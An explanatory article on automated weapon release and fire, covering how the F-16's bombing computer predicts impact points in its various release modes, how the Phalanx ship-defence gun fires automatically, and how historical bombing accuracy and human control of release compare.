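# Automated weapon release and fire: the F-16's computed impact point and the Navy's Phalanx gun

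## What parts of firing a weapon can be automated, and how did this begin?

Automated weapon release and fire means giving a machine some of the steps between finding a target and shooting at it. By 1980 the United States had put two well-known examples into service, and both remain in use. The bombing computer of the F-16 fighter shows the pilot where a bomb would land and in some modes times its release, but it cannot drop anything unless the pilot presses a button. Phalanx, a radar-directed 20 mm gun, defends a ship against missiles and aircraft in the last seconds of their approach. Once its crew has set it to automatic, the gun selects a target and fires without a further command.

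### The steps of an attack

Most attacks follow roughly the same steps: a person or machine detects a target, tracks its movement, identifies it, decides whether to attack, aims, releases the weapon, and then assesses whether it worked. Engineers call the technical core of this sequence fire control, which means measuring a target's position and motion and working out where to aim and when to fire. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 2*, a postwar US Navy textbook, reduces the problem of shooting from an aircraft to "who" (whether the other aircraft is friend or foe), "where" (its position relative to the gun) and "when" (when to open and cease fire). Only "where" had a largely automatic solution by then.

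The F-16 and Phalanx each have more than one way of dividing the work between a person and a computer. In the F-16's continuously computed impact point mode (CCIP), an aiming dot called the pipper marks where a bomb would land if the pilot dropped it now. In the continuously computed release point mode (CCRP), the pilot marks a target and the computer times the release. Phalanx has a manual mode, in which the computer recommends fire and a person gives the command, and an automatic mode, in which the system can fire without that command.

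| Step | F-16, CCIP | F-16, CCRP | Phalanx, manual | Phalanx, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pilot | Pilot, often with radar | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Pilot, by eye | Machine keeps the marked position | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Pilot | Pilot | Machine sorts by rule; person can check | Machine, by rule |
| Decide | Pilot | Pilot | Person, on the machine's recommendation | Machine; a person can stop it |
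| Aim | Machine computes the impact point; pilot steers the pipper onto the target | Machine computes the course; pilot steers | Machine | Machine |
| Release | Pilot presses the button | Machine picks the instant while the pilot holds the button | Person gives the command | Machine |
| Assess | Pilot | Pilot | Machine | Machine |

In CCRP (continuously computed release point) mode, the pilot chooses the target and the computer picks the instant at which the bomb leaves the aircraft. The bomb drops only if the pilot keeps the release button pressed, which engineers call release consent. This mode is the most likely to be mistaken for an automated decision to attack, but it automates only the timing of the release, and a person still decides whether to attack.

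For Phalanx, "identify" means checking whether a radar contact is approaching, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between set limits. Any contact that meets these conditions counts as a target, whether or not it is a missile. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Phalanx takes no account of the coded radio signal by which friendly aircraft identify themselves.

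### Fixed rules, and where the person stands

Both systems use rule-based automation, which means they act on conditions and formulas that engineers wrote and have learned nothing from data. A landmine is about the simplest case. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduce its logic to a single if–then rule that detonates the mine if the weight on it lies between two values. More capable machines add a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as the way a bomb falls, but fixed rules still determine what they do.

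*Software Requirements for the A-7E Aircraft* (Alspaugh, Faulk and colleagues, 1992) takes 473 pages to set out the rules for the software of a Navy attack aircraft that preceded the F-16. It defines a condition as a statement that stays true or false for some length of time, such as "the barometric altitude exceeds 5,000 feet." An event is the moment when a condition becomes true or false. Sets of conditions make up modes, and the document specifies what each of the computer's outputs must be in each mode, including the signal that releases a bomb. It also specifies how the software must respond to hardware failures and user mistakes. Engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory revised many details between 1978 and 1988 as they came to understand the requirements better, but the computer could not rewrite its own instructions in flight.

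Boulanin and Verbruggen define a second set of terms, which describe the person's role. A human is "in the loop" when the machine needs human input at some stage of the task. A human is "on the loop" when the machine can do the task alone but someone oversees it and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine operates alone and nobody can intervene. A person is in the loop in both F-16 modes and in Phalanx's manual mode, and on the loop in Phalanx's automatic mode. With a landmine, humans are out of the loop once the soldiers who laid it have left.

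The phrases are useful but imprecise, because they attach one label to a whole machine. Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to identify which functions a machine performs by itself, as in the table above. A ship's crew may be on the loop for the decision to fire but have no practical part in the aiming. The labels also don't show how navies set their guns in practice. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little public information to compare national practice, and only assume that short-range ship defences normally run with the human on the loop.

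### From the bombsight to the F-16

Bombing needed automatic calculation early. A bombardier had to allow for true airspeed, gravity, air resistance and wind, which was almost impossible in combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem*. In the Second World War, American bombardiers used the Norden bombsight. They entered wind, airspeed and altitude, and the bombsight calculated the aim point with an analog computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft. A link to the autopilot turned the bombardier's small corrections into changes of course.

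Computers took over the timing of bomb release in the same period, well before the F-16. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 2* describes bombing circuits in which either the bombardier's switch or the bombsight can send the electrical impulse that drops a bomb. It also covers toss bombing, in which the pilot dives at the target and pulls up, and the bomb releases automatically at a calculated point in the pull-up.

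In October 1943, the US Eighth Air Force sent more than 250 bombers against the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany. Their bombardiers had Norden sights, but only one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. This was partly because, when a bomb is dropped from high up, a small error in the altitude or closing speed produces a large error on the ground, even if the sight calculates correctly.

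The step that led to the F-16 came with the A-7, an attack aircraft that the Navy bought in 1963 as a simple daylight bomber. The Air Force joined the programme in 1965, and its requirement of April 1966 still specified an analog bombing computer because officials had considered and rejected a digital one. According to Head's *Innovation in Attack Aviation*, two deputy programme managers, Captain Robert Doss of the Navy and Colonel Robert Hails of the Air Force, reversed that choice. They commissioned four studies of the aircraft's electronics, took the agreed result to the Pentagon on 1 March 1967 and won approval. The manufacturer, LTV, then resisted an accuracy guarantee for months and did not sign until October.

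Bombing accuracy was measured in mils, where an error of one mil is a miss of one foot for every thousand feet between aircraft and target. The A-7A's analog system was accurate to about 20 mils, or 200 feet at a distance of 10,000 feet. The Air Force wanted 10 mils, and LTV offered 15. An officer of the wing that flew the Air Force version in Southeast Asia put its accuracy in service nearer 7 mils, and the Navy version achieved between four and six in trials in 1970. Some of this evidence is the recollection of people who loved the aircraft, and any bombing system does better on a practice range than in combat. Still, the trial result agrees with the pilots' memories, and the improvement over 20 mils is too large for nostalgia to explain.

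The new system connected a central digital computer to a radar and a head-up display, a glass plate that shows symbols over the pilot's outside view. Alspaugh and colleagues list CCIP among the A-7E's weapon delivery modes. They also list two buttons on the pilot's stick, one to designate a target and one to enable release. The F-16, which entered service at the end of the 1970s, has the same basic arrangement. The introduction to Head's account lists the F-16 among the strike fighters for which the digital A-7 opened the way. That claim is about the design idea and does not imply that the F-16 inherited the A-7's software.

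### From gun directors to Phalanx

The problem was harder for warships because their targets move fast and come towards them. During the Second World War, Bell Laboratories and the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Mark 56, a fire control system for naval guns. Boulanin and Verbruggen call it the first automatic air defence system, and they judge that such systems still work on the same principle, with a radar tracking the target and a computer aiming the weapon.

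Sailors also knew the faults of automatic tracking. NavWeaps carries a first-hand account of a 1967 gunnery exercise aboard the destroyer USS Halsey Powell, in which an aircraft towed a fabric sleeve as a target. The ship's radar-equipped gun director locked onto the tow cable and began to follow it towards the aircraft. Before anyone noticed, a 5-inch shell cut the cable about halfway along. The operators had known that the radar was prone to following the cable.

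On 21 October 1967, within days of LTV signing the A-7 contract, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Three hit, according to JTA's news report from the time, *Israel Reports 15 Dead 48 Wounded 36 Missing in Egyptian Attack*. (NavWeaps places the sinking during the Six-Day War, but that war had ended in June; the U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976) also dates it to October.) Fleets had built their air defences against piloted aircraft. A missile was smaller and flew lower, and a small country could launch it from a small boat. Flying a little below the speed of sound, such a missile covers a mile in five or six seconds, which leaves hardly any time for one person to report a contact, a second to judge it and a third to aim.

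Work on automatic ship defence began before the Eilat was sunk. The British and American navies had already been thinking about anti-ship missiles for about a decade, according to Naval Gazing, a naval history site. The US Navy first tested a short-range defensive missile system aboard USS Bradley in February 1967, eight months before the sinking. The loss of the Eilat made the problem urgent. Navies fitted radar jammers and chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar, and bought defensive missiles. The US Navy also ordered a gun as a last resort.

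To save time, Phalanx's designers used an existing gun, the six-barrelled M61 Vulcan, which the F-16 also carries. The Navy's experience aboard USS Coontz in 1973 suggests that the gun was not the difficult part. The ship received two closely related Army weapons. A gunner aimed one by hand while a shipmate gave him the range by telephone, and a radar and fire control computer aimed the other. The Navy concluded that neither was effective against aircraft and removed both around 1977. Phalanx differed in its control system, which tracks both the target and its own bullets by radar and corrects the aim by the distance between them. It also combined every step from search to ceasefire in one mounting that a shipyard could bolt to a clear patch of deck.

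General Dynamics, which also built the F-16, had a Phalanx prototype aboard USS King for evaluation in 1973. Two years later the Navy put another on an empty hulk, the former USS Alfred A. Cunningham, and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed them all before they arrived. In 1977, during sea trials aboard USS Bigelow, the gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* confirms the Bigelow trials and the start of production in 1978, with 23 guns on order for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file also dates production to 1978 and lists the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea as the first ship to receive the finished weapon, in 1980.

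### How far automatic air defence spread

Phalanx belongs to a class that navies call close-in weapon systems, which are short-range weapons for stopping threats that have passed a ship's other defences. The Soviet Union fielded the AK-630, a six-barrelled 30 mm gun that is aimed using a separate radar. The Netherlands produced Goalkeeper, which has a seven-barrelled gun of the same calibre. The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only close-in system in service that can search, evaluate, track, engage and assess by itself. But Boulanin and Verbruggen treat Goalkeeper and Phalanx as working in the same way, which seems to conflict with the Navy's claim. It is safer to say that Phalanx became the most common close-in system. According to NavWeaps, about 900 had been built by February 2007, and the navies of 22 nations had them.

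The broadest count of automatic air defences is Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 SIPRI survey, which found them in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The United States had produced eleven systems and Russia eight. The oldest still in use was the Soviet S-75 Dvina, a missile system from 1957. The survey counts any air defence whose computer can prioritise, select and potentially attack targets, so its figures cover far more than ships' guns and include long-range missile batteries such as the American Patriot. Many of those would normally wait for an operator's approval before launching. The 89 countries therefore owned weapons capable of automatic fire, but the figure does not show how many ever switched it on.

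Automated firing had become common at sea by the time Kunstmann (2025) described it in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the US Navy's test centre at Dahlgren, Virginia. Most large modern warships carry a close-in system with a gun, missiles or both.

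## How does the F-16 calculate where a bomb will land?

The F-16's bombing computer recalculates the bomb's predicted fall many times a second to place the pipper on the head-up display. An unguided bomb has no motor and cannot steer, so its path after release depends on its initial position and velocity, gravity, and the air it falls through. The computer has to measure or estimate each of these.

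For decades, pilots bombed without this help. They chose a dive angle, speed and release height in advance, set the sight for that combination and tried to fly it exactly. *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* (1996), a US Air Force manual for F-16 pilots, still taught the method in case the computer failed, and it lists how far small mistakes move the bomb's impact. If the pilot plans a 30-degree dive and releases with the sight on the target, but the dive is 5 degrees too shallow, the bomb lands 189 feet short. Flying 20 knots too slowly puts it 85 feet short, and 5 degrees of bank puts it 105 feet to one side. The computer removes most of these errors by using the aircraft's actual dive angle, speed and bank to position the pipper.

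### The inputs

According to the manual, computed bombing depends on a working computer, a well-aligned inertial navigation system and an accurate measure of distance. The inertial system senses the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and adds them up to track its velocity and attitude (the tilt of its nose and wings). Velocity matters most because the bomb has the aircraft's velocity when it starts to fall. This velocity is measured over the ground, so it already includes any sideways drift caused by wind. Errors build up during a flight. The manual suggests that pilots in a formation compare their groundspeeds before an attack, and the readings should agree to within two knots (about 1 m/s).

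The computer normally uses the radar to find the aircraft's height above the target. The radar measures the slant range, the straight-line distance to the ground under the pipper, and the computer multiplies this by the sine of the angle between that line and the horizontal. A slant range of 2,300 m at 40.8 degrees below the horizontal gives a height of 1,500 m. If the radar loses its lock on the ground, the computer instead uses barometric altitude, measured from air pressure, and subtracts the target's elevation. It takes that elevation from whichever navigation point the pilot has selected, so the procedure in the manual is for pilots to select the target's own point even when the radar is working.

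Radar ranging is also less reliable over very rough ground, where the measured distance changes quickly and the pipper jumps about, or when an enemy jams the radar. Barometric altitude can give a steadier result in those conditions. *T-45C Weapons System* (2003), a manual for a US Navy training jet, describes a worse version of this problem. The jet relies on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft rather than above the target, so the pipper may jump as the aircraft crosses hills.

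*Bombology* (1990), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by a veteran fighter pilot, says that air data computers also collect the air's temperature and density, which the central computer combines with wind speed and direction. Comparing the aircraft's motion through the air with its motion over the ground gives the wind at the aircraft's height. The computer has to rely on a model for the air further down.

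The last input is the type of bomb. The pilot selects it on a control panel, along with the number to drop and the spacing between them, and the computer uses stored data on how that type falls.

### The fall without air

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* begins its theory of bombing with a bomb that falls in a vacuum, where only gravity acts on it. Let *h* be the height above the target, *V* the aircraft's speed, *θ* the dive angle, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *t* the time of fall. The aircraft's velocity splits into a downward part, *V* sin *θ*, and a forward part, *V* cos *θ*. The bomb keeps the forward part unchanged and gains downward speed:

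*h* = (*V* sin *θ*)*t* + ½*gt*²

*x* = (*V* cos *θ*)*t*

The first equation gives the time of fall, and the second turns that time into a forward distance, *x*.

Take an aircraft at 1,500 m, flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive. It descends at 100 m/s and moves forward at 173.2 m/s. The first equation becomes 1500 = 100*t* + 4.905*t*², and the quadratic formula gives

*t* = (−100 + √(100² + 4 × 4.905 × 1500)) ÷ 9.81 ≈ 10.05 s

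In that time the bomb travels forward 173.2 × 10.05, or about 1,740 m. An aircraft that continued its dive in a straight line would hit the ground about 2,600 m ahead. The bomb lands about 860 m short of that point, so the pilot has to aim the aircraft well beyond the target.

### What drag and wind add

Air resistance pushes against the bomb's motion through the air, and it grows with the density of the air and with the square of the bomb's airspeed. If **v** is the bomb's velocity and **w** is the wind, the acceleration is

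**a** = **g** − *k*|**v** − **w**|(**v** − **w**)

where *k* rises with air density, with the bomb's frontal area and with a coefficient for its shape, and falls with its mass. This equation has no neat solution, because the drag at each instant depends on the speed at that instant. A computer can advance the bomb in small steps of time, updating its velocity at each step until it reaches the ground. Alternatively, it can use the vacuum formulas with corrections that engineers have fitted in advance. McDonnell Douglas' *Flight Control Requirements for Weapon Delivery* (1976), a study for the Air Force, has an appendix on "modified vacuum trajectory equations", a name that suggests the second method.

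The size of the drag correction depends on the release height. If drag slows the bomb by half a percent every second, which is roughly right for a streamlined bomb, the bomb in the worked example would land about 15 m short of the point calculated for a vacuum. Released from 4,500 m in the same dive at the same speed, it would land about 95 m short.

Wind affects a falling bomb only through drag, which slowly pulls the bomb from the horizontal velocity it had at release towards the velocity of the surrounding air. With the light drag assumed above, a 10 m/s error in the computer's wind estimate moves the impact by only about 3 m. Air & Space Forces Magazine also treats the wind's effect on the falling bomb as negligible. It identifies the main problem as the aircraft's sideways drift, which the inertial system measures directly. However, *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* warns that with strong winds or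 high-drag bombs, a further correction visibly tilts the aiming symbols downwind.

### From the ground to the glass

The computed impact point is 1,740 m ahead of the aircraft and 1,500 m below it, so a line from the pilot's eye to that point slopes down at 40.8 degrees. The aircraft's path slopes down at 30 degrees, and a symbol called the flight path marker shows its direction on the display. The computer therefore draws the pipper 10.8 degrees below the marker. Because the display moves with the aircraft, the computer must use the measured pitch and roll to position the pipper on the glass.

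The F-16's canopy bends light slightly, and each canopy does so differently. The F-16A's computer corrects for this with factors that should match the numbers on a plate near the canopy rail. According to the manual, pilots should expect bombing errors if they don't match. The computer applies these factors to the pipper but not to the bomb fall line, which runs from the flight path marker down towards the pipper, so the two may look slightly misaligned. If they do, pilots should aim with the pipper.

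The pilot steers until the bomb fall line runs through the target, then holds the dive steady while the pipper slides up the line to the target. In the worked example, the predicted impact point moves across the ground at about 86 m/s. In level flight at the same speed, it would move at the aircraft's full 200 m/s, which makes the moment of release harder to judge. The manual gives this slower movement as one reason dive bombing is more accurate.

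In level flight, the impact point is also too low for the display to show. From 1,500 m at 200 m/s, the line to the impact point slopes down at 23 degrees, but the display can show the pipper only about 14 degrees below the axis of the nose. The computer then holds the pipper at that limit and automatically delays the release.

### How errors become misses

In the worked example, an error of 1 m/s in forward speed moves the impact point by about 10 m, because the error lasts for the whole fall. The manual accepts a difference of this size, about two knots, as normal between aircraft. If the pilot presses the button a tenth of a second late, the aircraft has moved 17 m forward but also dropped 10 m, so the bomb lands about 9 m long.

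An error in height has two effects that partly cancel. If the ground is 30 m lower than the computer's figure, the bomb falls for another 0.15 seconds and lands about 26 m further on than predicted. But the pilot has put the pipper on the target by eye, and that line of sight also meets the lower ground about 35 m further on, so the bomb lands about 9 m short of the target. The Air Force's table for manual bombing involves the same geometry and gives a similar error of 27 feet (8 m) for a release 100 feet too high in a 30-degree dive. The same height error matters less in steeper dives, causing a miss of 77 feet in a 10-degree dive but only 5 feet in one of the table's 45-degree dives.

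The table below applies the same errors to a release from 4,500 m (about 15,000 feet) at the same speed and dive angle. Every row ignores drag except the wind row, which uses the light drag assumed earlier.

| Error | Miss from 1,500 m | Miss from 4,500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ground 30 m lower than the computer has it | 9 m | 9 m |
| Forward speed wrong by 1 m/s | 10 m | 22 m |
| Button pressed 0.1 s late | 9 m | 12 m |
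| Pipper 3 mils short of or beyond the target | 11 m | 23 m |
| Wind different from the estimate by 10 m/s | 3 m | 12 m |
| Target moving at 10 m/s | 100 m | 218 m |

Independent errors are rarely all in the same direction, so engineers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Combined this way, the errors in the first four rows come to about 19 m from the lower release and 35 m from the higher one. At the lower release's slant range, 19 m is about 8 mils, close to the 7 mils an officer reported for the A-7 in Southeast Asia. The error sizes chosen here are therefore at least plausible.

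*MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* attributes misses in computed deliveries to the pilot, the inertial system or the ranging, and tells pilots to suspect themselves first. They may have released the bomb before the pipper settled, or pushed and pulled on the stick. Ranging errors make a bomb land only long or short, while inertial errors can send it in any direction. The McDonnell Douglas study used computer programs to predict the spread of impacts from the errors of both the sensors and a simulated pilot. It found that an aircraft with better handling could track a target more steadily and deliver weapons more effectively.

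Pilots also correct for errors whose cause they cannot find. If the first bomb lands 50 feet long, the pilot aims the next one 50 feet short. Squadrons keep records of how each aircraft's bombs tend to fall, although the manual advises pilots to check how recent the last pilot's note is, and how experienced that pilot was, before trusting it. The computer does not make this correction itself, so it will repeat the same error on every pass.

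### What the computer cannot check

Some of the inputs come from people, and the computer cannot independently check them. In barometric mode, one of these is the target's elevation. If the stored elevation is 100 m too high, the bomb in the worked example lands about 30 m short, and the display shows no sign of the error.

The calculation also depends on the pilot selecting the right weapon. Some bombs have tails that slow them sharply, so that a low-flying aircraft can get clear of the explosion. If the pilot selects the streamlined version but the aircraft is carrying one with ten times the drag, the bomb in the worked example would land about 150 m short of the pipper. Even with the right data, the first moments of the fall can be irregular. According to the manual, high-altitude dives lead to releases near the speed of sound, where bombs separate from the aircraft unpredictably.

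The calculation also assumes that the target is stationary. During a ten-second fall, a truck moving at 36 km/h travels 100 m, far more than any of the sensor errors above. The pilot can aim ahead of the truck but has to estimate how far.

The pipper marks a place on the ground but does not show what is there. According to the manual, pilots should expect camouflage, and false targets placed near real ones to attract attention. A bomb can therefore land exactly where the pilot aimed and destroy a decoy.

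### Accuracy on the range and at Osirak

According to Air Force Magazine (2010), half the bombs dropped by American bombers in 1943 landed within 1,200 feet of the aiming point. This distance, called the circular error probable (CEP), fell to about 1,000 feet by the end of the war. Dive bombing in a small aircraft was much more accurate, even without a computer. Fighter pilots had to average a miss of less than 140 feet to qualify, and most averaged 50 feet or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

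That record understates the computer's contribution. The pilots achieved it on practice ranges, where they could repeat the same approach and correct for the wind. In Vietnam, enemy fire forced them to release from greater heights and bad weather forced them into unusual approaches, so their accuracy fell. A computed sight lets the pilot attack from an unplanned direction and angle. The A-7 achieved four to six mils in trials in 1970, which would be a miss of 20 to 30 feet at a slant range of 5,000 feet. This is better than a good pilot could do manually, but not enormously so, and most of the gain comes in poor conditions.

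The best-known success of the F-16's bombing computer came on 7 June 1981, when eight Israeli F-16s attacked the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel had guided bombs, but weather complicated their use and they required a steady flight pattern. Air Force Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) reports that the F-16's computerised sight supported the decision to use unguided bombs. The planners calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor, and that 16 well-aimed bombs would have a 99 percent chance of success. If each bomb's chance of hitting was independent, this implies that they expected about three in four to hit.

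The aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet four miles from the target, dived at 35 degrees and more than 600 miles an hour, and released their bombs at 3,500 feet. By the drag-free equations, the bombs fell for just under six seconds from a slant range of about 1.7 km. Fourteen of the 16 hit, and Colonel Iftach Spector, who had joined the mission late and missed part of the training, dropped the other two. The raid shows how well the method can work under good conditions. The target was a white concrete dome in clear view, and the Iraqi gunners were at supper with their radars switched off.

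### Medium altitude in 1991

Ten years later, F-16s attacked the same nuclear complex with much worse results. On the third day of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, 56 of them bombed it in daylight with unguided bombs. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reports that assessments of the damage were "very poor". Over three days of attacks, 77 F-16s dropped 170 bombs on the site. By then it was one of the three most heavily defended areas in Iraq, and its defenders were at their posts.

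Before the war, US crews had trained to attack at low altitude. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996) records that they abandoned this early in the campaign. Flying higher kept aircraft away from guns and short-range missiles, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tank Plinking*, crews who had trained low for years, including F-16 crews, at first thought it "unnatural" and even "suicidal" to loiter over an enemy army at medium altitude. The F-16's formulas had not changed, but its bombs now fell for longer. As the table above shows, an error in speed or aim causes about twice as large a miss from 4,500 m as from 1,500 m.

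GAO concluded overall that unguided bombs were not accurate from medium to high altitude against point targets, which are single small objects such as a bridge or a bunker. Some pilots had told its investigators they were confident of hitting anything they could see, even with unguided bombs. The results fall between these views. F-16s attacked 34 strategic targets using only 2,000-pound unguided bombs, and damage assessments rated 18 of them, or 53 percent, as successfully destroyed. A target could receive many bombs over several attacks, so this is not a hit rate. Some assessments may have come before the final strike, which would make the figure too low.

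An estimate from the Project on Defense Alternatives, a defence policy research group, is a better guide to the accuracy of each bomb. It found that hitting a 6,000-square-foot target took 176 bombs in Vietnam and 30 unguided bombs in 1991. If those 30 bombs produced one hit on average and scattered evenly around the aiming point, the circular error in 1991 was about 200 feet. At the slant range of the 4,500 m release, this is roughly 10 mils, or about twice the A-7's result in trials. On those assumptions, distance explains a good part of the poor accuracy. The rest would have to come from conditions that a practice range lacks, such as enemy fire, haze and unfamiliar winds.

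Air Power Australia, a defence analysis site, argues that 1991 was for this reason an unfair test of unguided bombing, and that the same bombs would have done better in a more conventional campaign with more low-level attacks. This is right about the geometry, but the defences drove the aircraft upwards, and any enemy with guns and shoulder-fired missiles can do the same. An aiming method that works best at 3,500 feet is less useful if the pilot cannot safely fly that low.

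### How guided bombs changed the method's importance

A laser-guided bomb can correct its path after release. It has a sensor that detects laser light reflected from the target, and fins that steer the bomb towards it. Air Power Australia gives the Paveway II, a common type, a circular error of about 20 feet, which is smaller than almost every error in the table above. The computer's prediction therefore only has to be accurate enough for the bomb to steer itself to the target. However, the Paveway II's simple guidance still restricted the positions from which an aircraft could usefully drop it.

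The Project on Defense Alternatives equates one laser-guided bomb with the 30 unguided ones, but aircraft used more than one per target in the combat cases GAO examined. GAO looked at 20 single aiming points attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs of 1991 and found that each had received at least two, with an average of four. Many of these were hardened bunkers or bridges, which could survive a direct hit. Smoke, cloud and dust could also block the laser.

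GAO concluded that there was no consistent relationship between using guided bombs and destroying targets. In September 1996, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the findings, calling it difficult to imagine worse military advice. The critics have the better case on the narrow question of whether a guided bomb lands closer to its aiming point. GAO compared targets, and commanders had often sent guided bombs against the hardest ones, so its figures are weak evidence of how the two kinds of bomb would have performed against the same buildings. GAO also reported that guided bombs were sometimes highly accurate even from high altitude, and that unguided ones were not.

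The older method stayed in use because unguided bombs were much cheaper. In 1991 an unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one about $30,000, and unguided weapons made up 92 percent of the munitions that US forces used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, after the Gulf War the Air Force fitted much of its F-16 fleet with LANTIRN, a pair of pods for night navigation and targeting that also let the aircraft use laser-guided bombs. Pilots still learned to drop unguided bombs. For releases above 15,000 feet, *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* advises pilots with satellite navigation and accurate target coordinates to consider CCRP, in which the computer times the release, because it reduces the error of aiming by eye.

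## Who releases the F-16's bomb, the pilot or the computer?

In ordinary CCIP bombing, the pilot releases the bomb by pressing the button when the pipper reaches the target. People who describe CCIP as automated launch are confusing it with CCRP and a similar mode called dive-toss, in which the computer times the release. They are easy to confuse because the computer also times the release in CCIP when the predicted impact point is too far below the nose for the display to show.

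### Pressing the button in CCIP

The F-16 manual, *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5*, sets out the sequence. The pilot selects CCIP, checks the type and number of bombs, and arms the weapons with a separate switch. After rolling into the dive, the pilot has three to five seconds to line up. Raising the nose to bring the pipper onto the target sooner causes a release from too high and makes the bomb less accurate. When the pipper reaches the target, the pilot presses the button. If the aircraft reaches its minimum release height first, the pilot has to give up the attack.

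In computed impact point mode, the computer cannot start an attack, and the bomb will drop even if the pilot presses the release button before the pipper (the aiming dot) is on the target. The computer times only the later bombs in a string. The pilot sets the number of bombs and their spacing beforehand and holds the button down until they have all gone, because letting go early may leave some on the aircraft.

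### When the impact point is below the display

When the impact point lies below the display's 14-degree limit, a delay cue appears. The pilot still flies the pipper to the target and presses the button, but the press now marks the target and the computer delays the release. The pilot holds the button down and follows the steering symbols that appear. A mark called the solution cue moves towards the flight path marker, and the bomb drops when the two meet. A quick tap of the button, which would release a single bomb in ordinary CCIP, may release nothing here.

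According to the manual, the delay is usually less than a second, and the pilot may not notice the steering symbols before the bomb is released. The drag-free equations give a similar delay of about 0.7 seconds for a fairly shallow dive of 18 degrees at 200 m/s, with release at 1,500 m and the nose pointing along the flight path.

In level flight at the same height and speed, the delay is much longer. The pipper marks a point 6.0 km ahead, but a bomb dropped then would land only 3.5 km ahead. The aircraft has to fly another 2.5 km before releasing the bomb, which takes about 12.6 seconds. So in the same mode, the pilot may have almost no time to reconsider or quite a lot.

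### Dive-toss and CCRP

Dive-toss is the F-16's form of toss bombing. During the dive, the pilot places a box over the target on the head-up display and marks the target, which fixes the box to that spot on the ground. The pilot then starts to pull out of the dive, keeping the flight path marker on a steering line. If the button is down when the solution cue meets the marker, the computer releases the bomb. The aircraft may be descending, level or climbing at release, depending on how hard and how soon the pilot pulls.

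The computer calculates its maximum range by assuming an immediate 5 g pull (five times the normal force of gravity) into a 45-degree climb. Without drag, a bomb released at that angle at 250 m/s would travel about 6.4 km and take 36 seconds to land. The pilot can cancel the attack until the bomb is released, but nobody can call it back after that.

In dive-toss, F-16 pilots can mark the target and release the bomb with separate buttons, as in the A-7E, but according to the manual, using the release button for both is easiest. They press it to mark the target and hold it until the bomb drops, so the same press also gives consent to release.

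CCRP is for targets that the pilot cannot see, for example at night or through cloud. The target usually starts as a set of stored coordinates. In the F-16A, selecting CCRP makes the current navigation point the target. The pilot can correct its position by moving the radar cursors over the target's echo, or over a landmark at a known distance and bearing from it. The pilot then steers along the line while holding the button, and can fly level, dive or pull up to throw the bomb, and the computer adjusts the release to suit the maneuver.

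| Mode | Who chooses the target | Who fixes the instant of release | How the pilot can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIP | Pilot, by eye | Pilot | Don't press the button |
| CCIP with delayed release | Pilot, by eye | Computer | Let go before the release |
| Dive-toss | Pilot, by eye | Computer | Let go before the release |
| CCRP | Pilot, by selecting coordinates and often checking them on radar | Computer | Let go before the release |

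### Does holding the button amount to control?

There is a strong case that the pilot controls the release, because the pilot has chosen the target and can stop the attack at any time before release by lifting a thumb. The computer can also prevent a release. In dive-toss, it blocks the bomb if the target is more than 5,000 feet to one side of where the bomb would go, so a drop requires both the pilot's consent and a workable solution.

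A pilot who holds the button down consents to an attack, but not always to the exact place where the bomb will land. After marking a target in dive-toss, the pilot can still move the box to refine the aim. The manual warns pilots to be "extremely careful" when moving it with the button down. If the box moves back towards the aircraft too quickly, it may cross a point that satisfies the release conditions, and the bomb will drop before the pilot can correct the aim.

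Pressing the button can also have an effect the pilot doesn't intend. The manual warns that if a pilot is still holding the button after a bombing run and switches to an air-to-air mode with live missiles aboard, the aircraft fires the selected missile. Both modes use the same button, so consent depends on the pilot knowing which mode the aircraft is in.

CCRP relies more on information that the pilot cannot check by looking outside. If someone has entered the bearing to a landmark backwards, the cursors will be in the wrong place. When the pilot enlarges the radar picture, the cursors stay in the centre, and the pilot can easily believe that the aircraft is heading straight for the target when it isn't. A pilot who holds the button in these conditions is approving a set of coordinates that may be wrong.

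Camouflage and decoys can also mislead a pilot who thinks he sees the target. The stored position may still be right, so the manual recommends examining the marked spot closely before attacking a more obvious target nearby.

Holding the button therefore gives the pilot real control over whether to attack, but less over where the bomb lands. In modes with automatic release, the pilot does not control the exact moment of release. This hardly matters for a fixed target that the pilot has identified correctly, because the computer times the release better than a person could.

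### An F-16 that flew the attack itself

In all of these modes the pilot still flies the aircraft, following the steering line the computer draws. In the 1980s, engineers in the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI) research programme automated this step too on a modified F-16. Their Automated Maneuvering Attack System connected fire control to flight control, so the computer's steering commands moved the aircraft directly.

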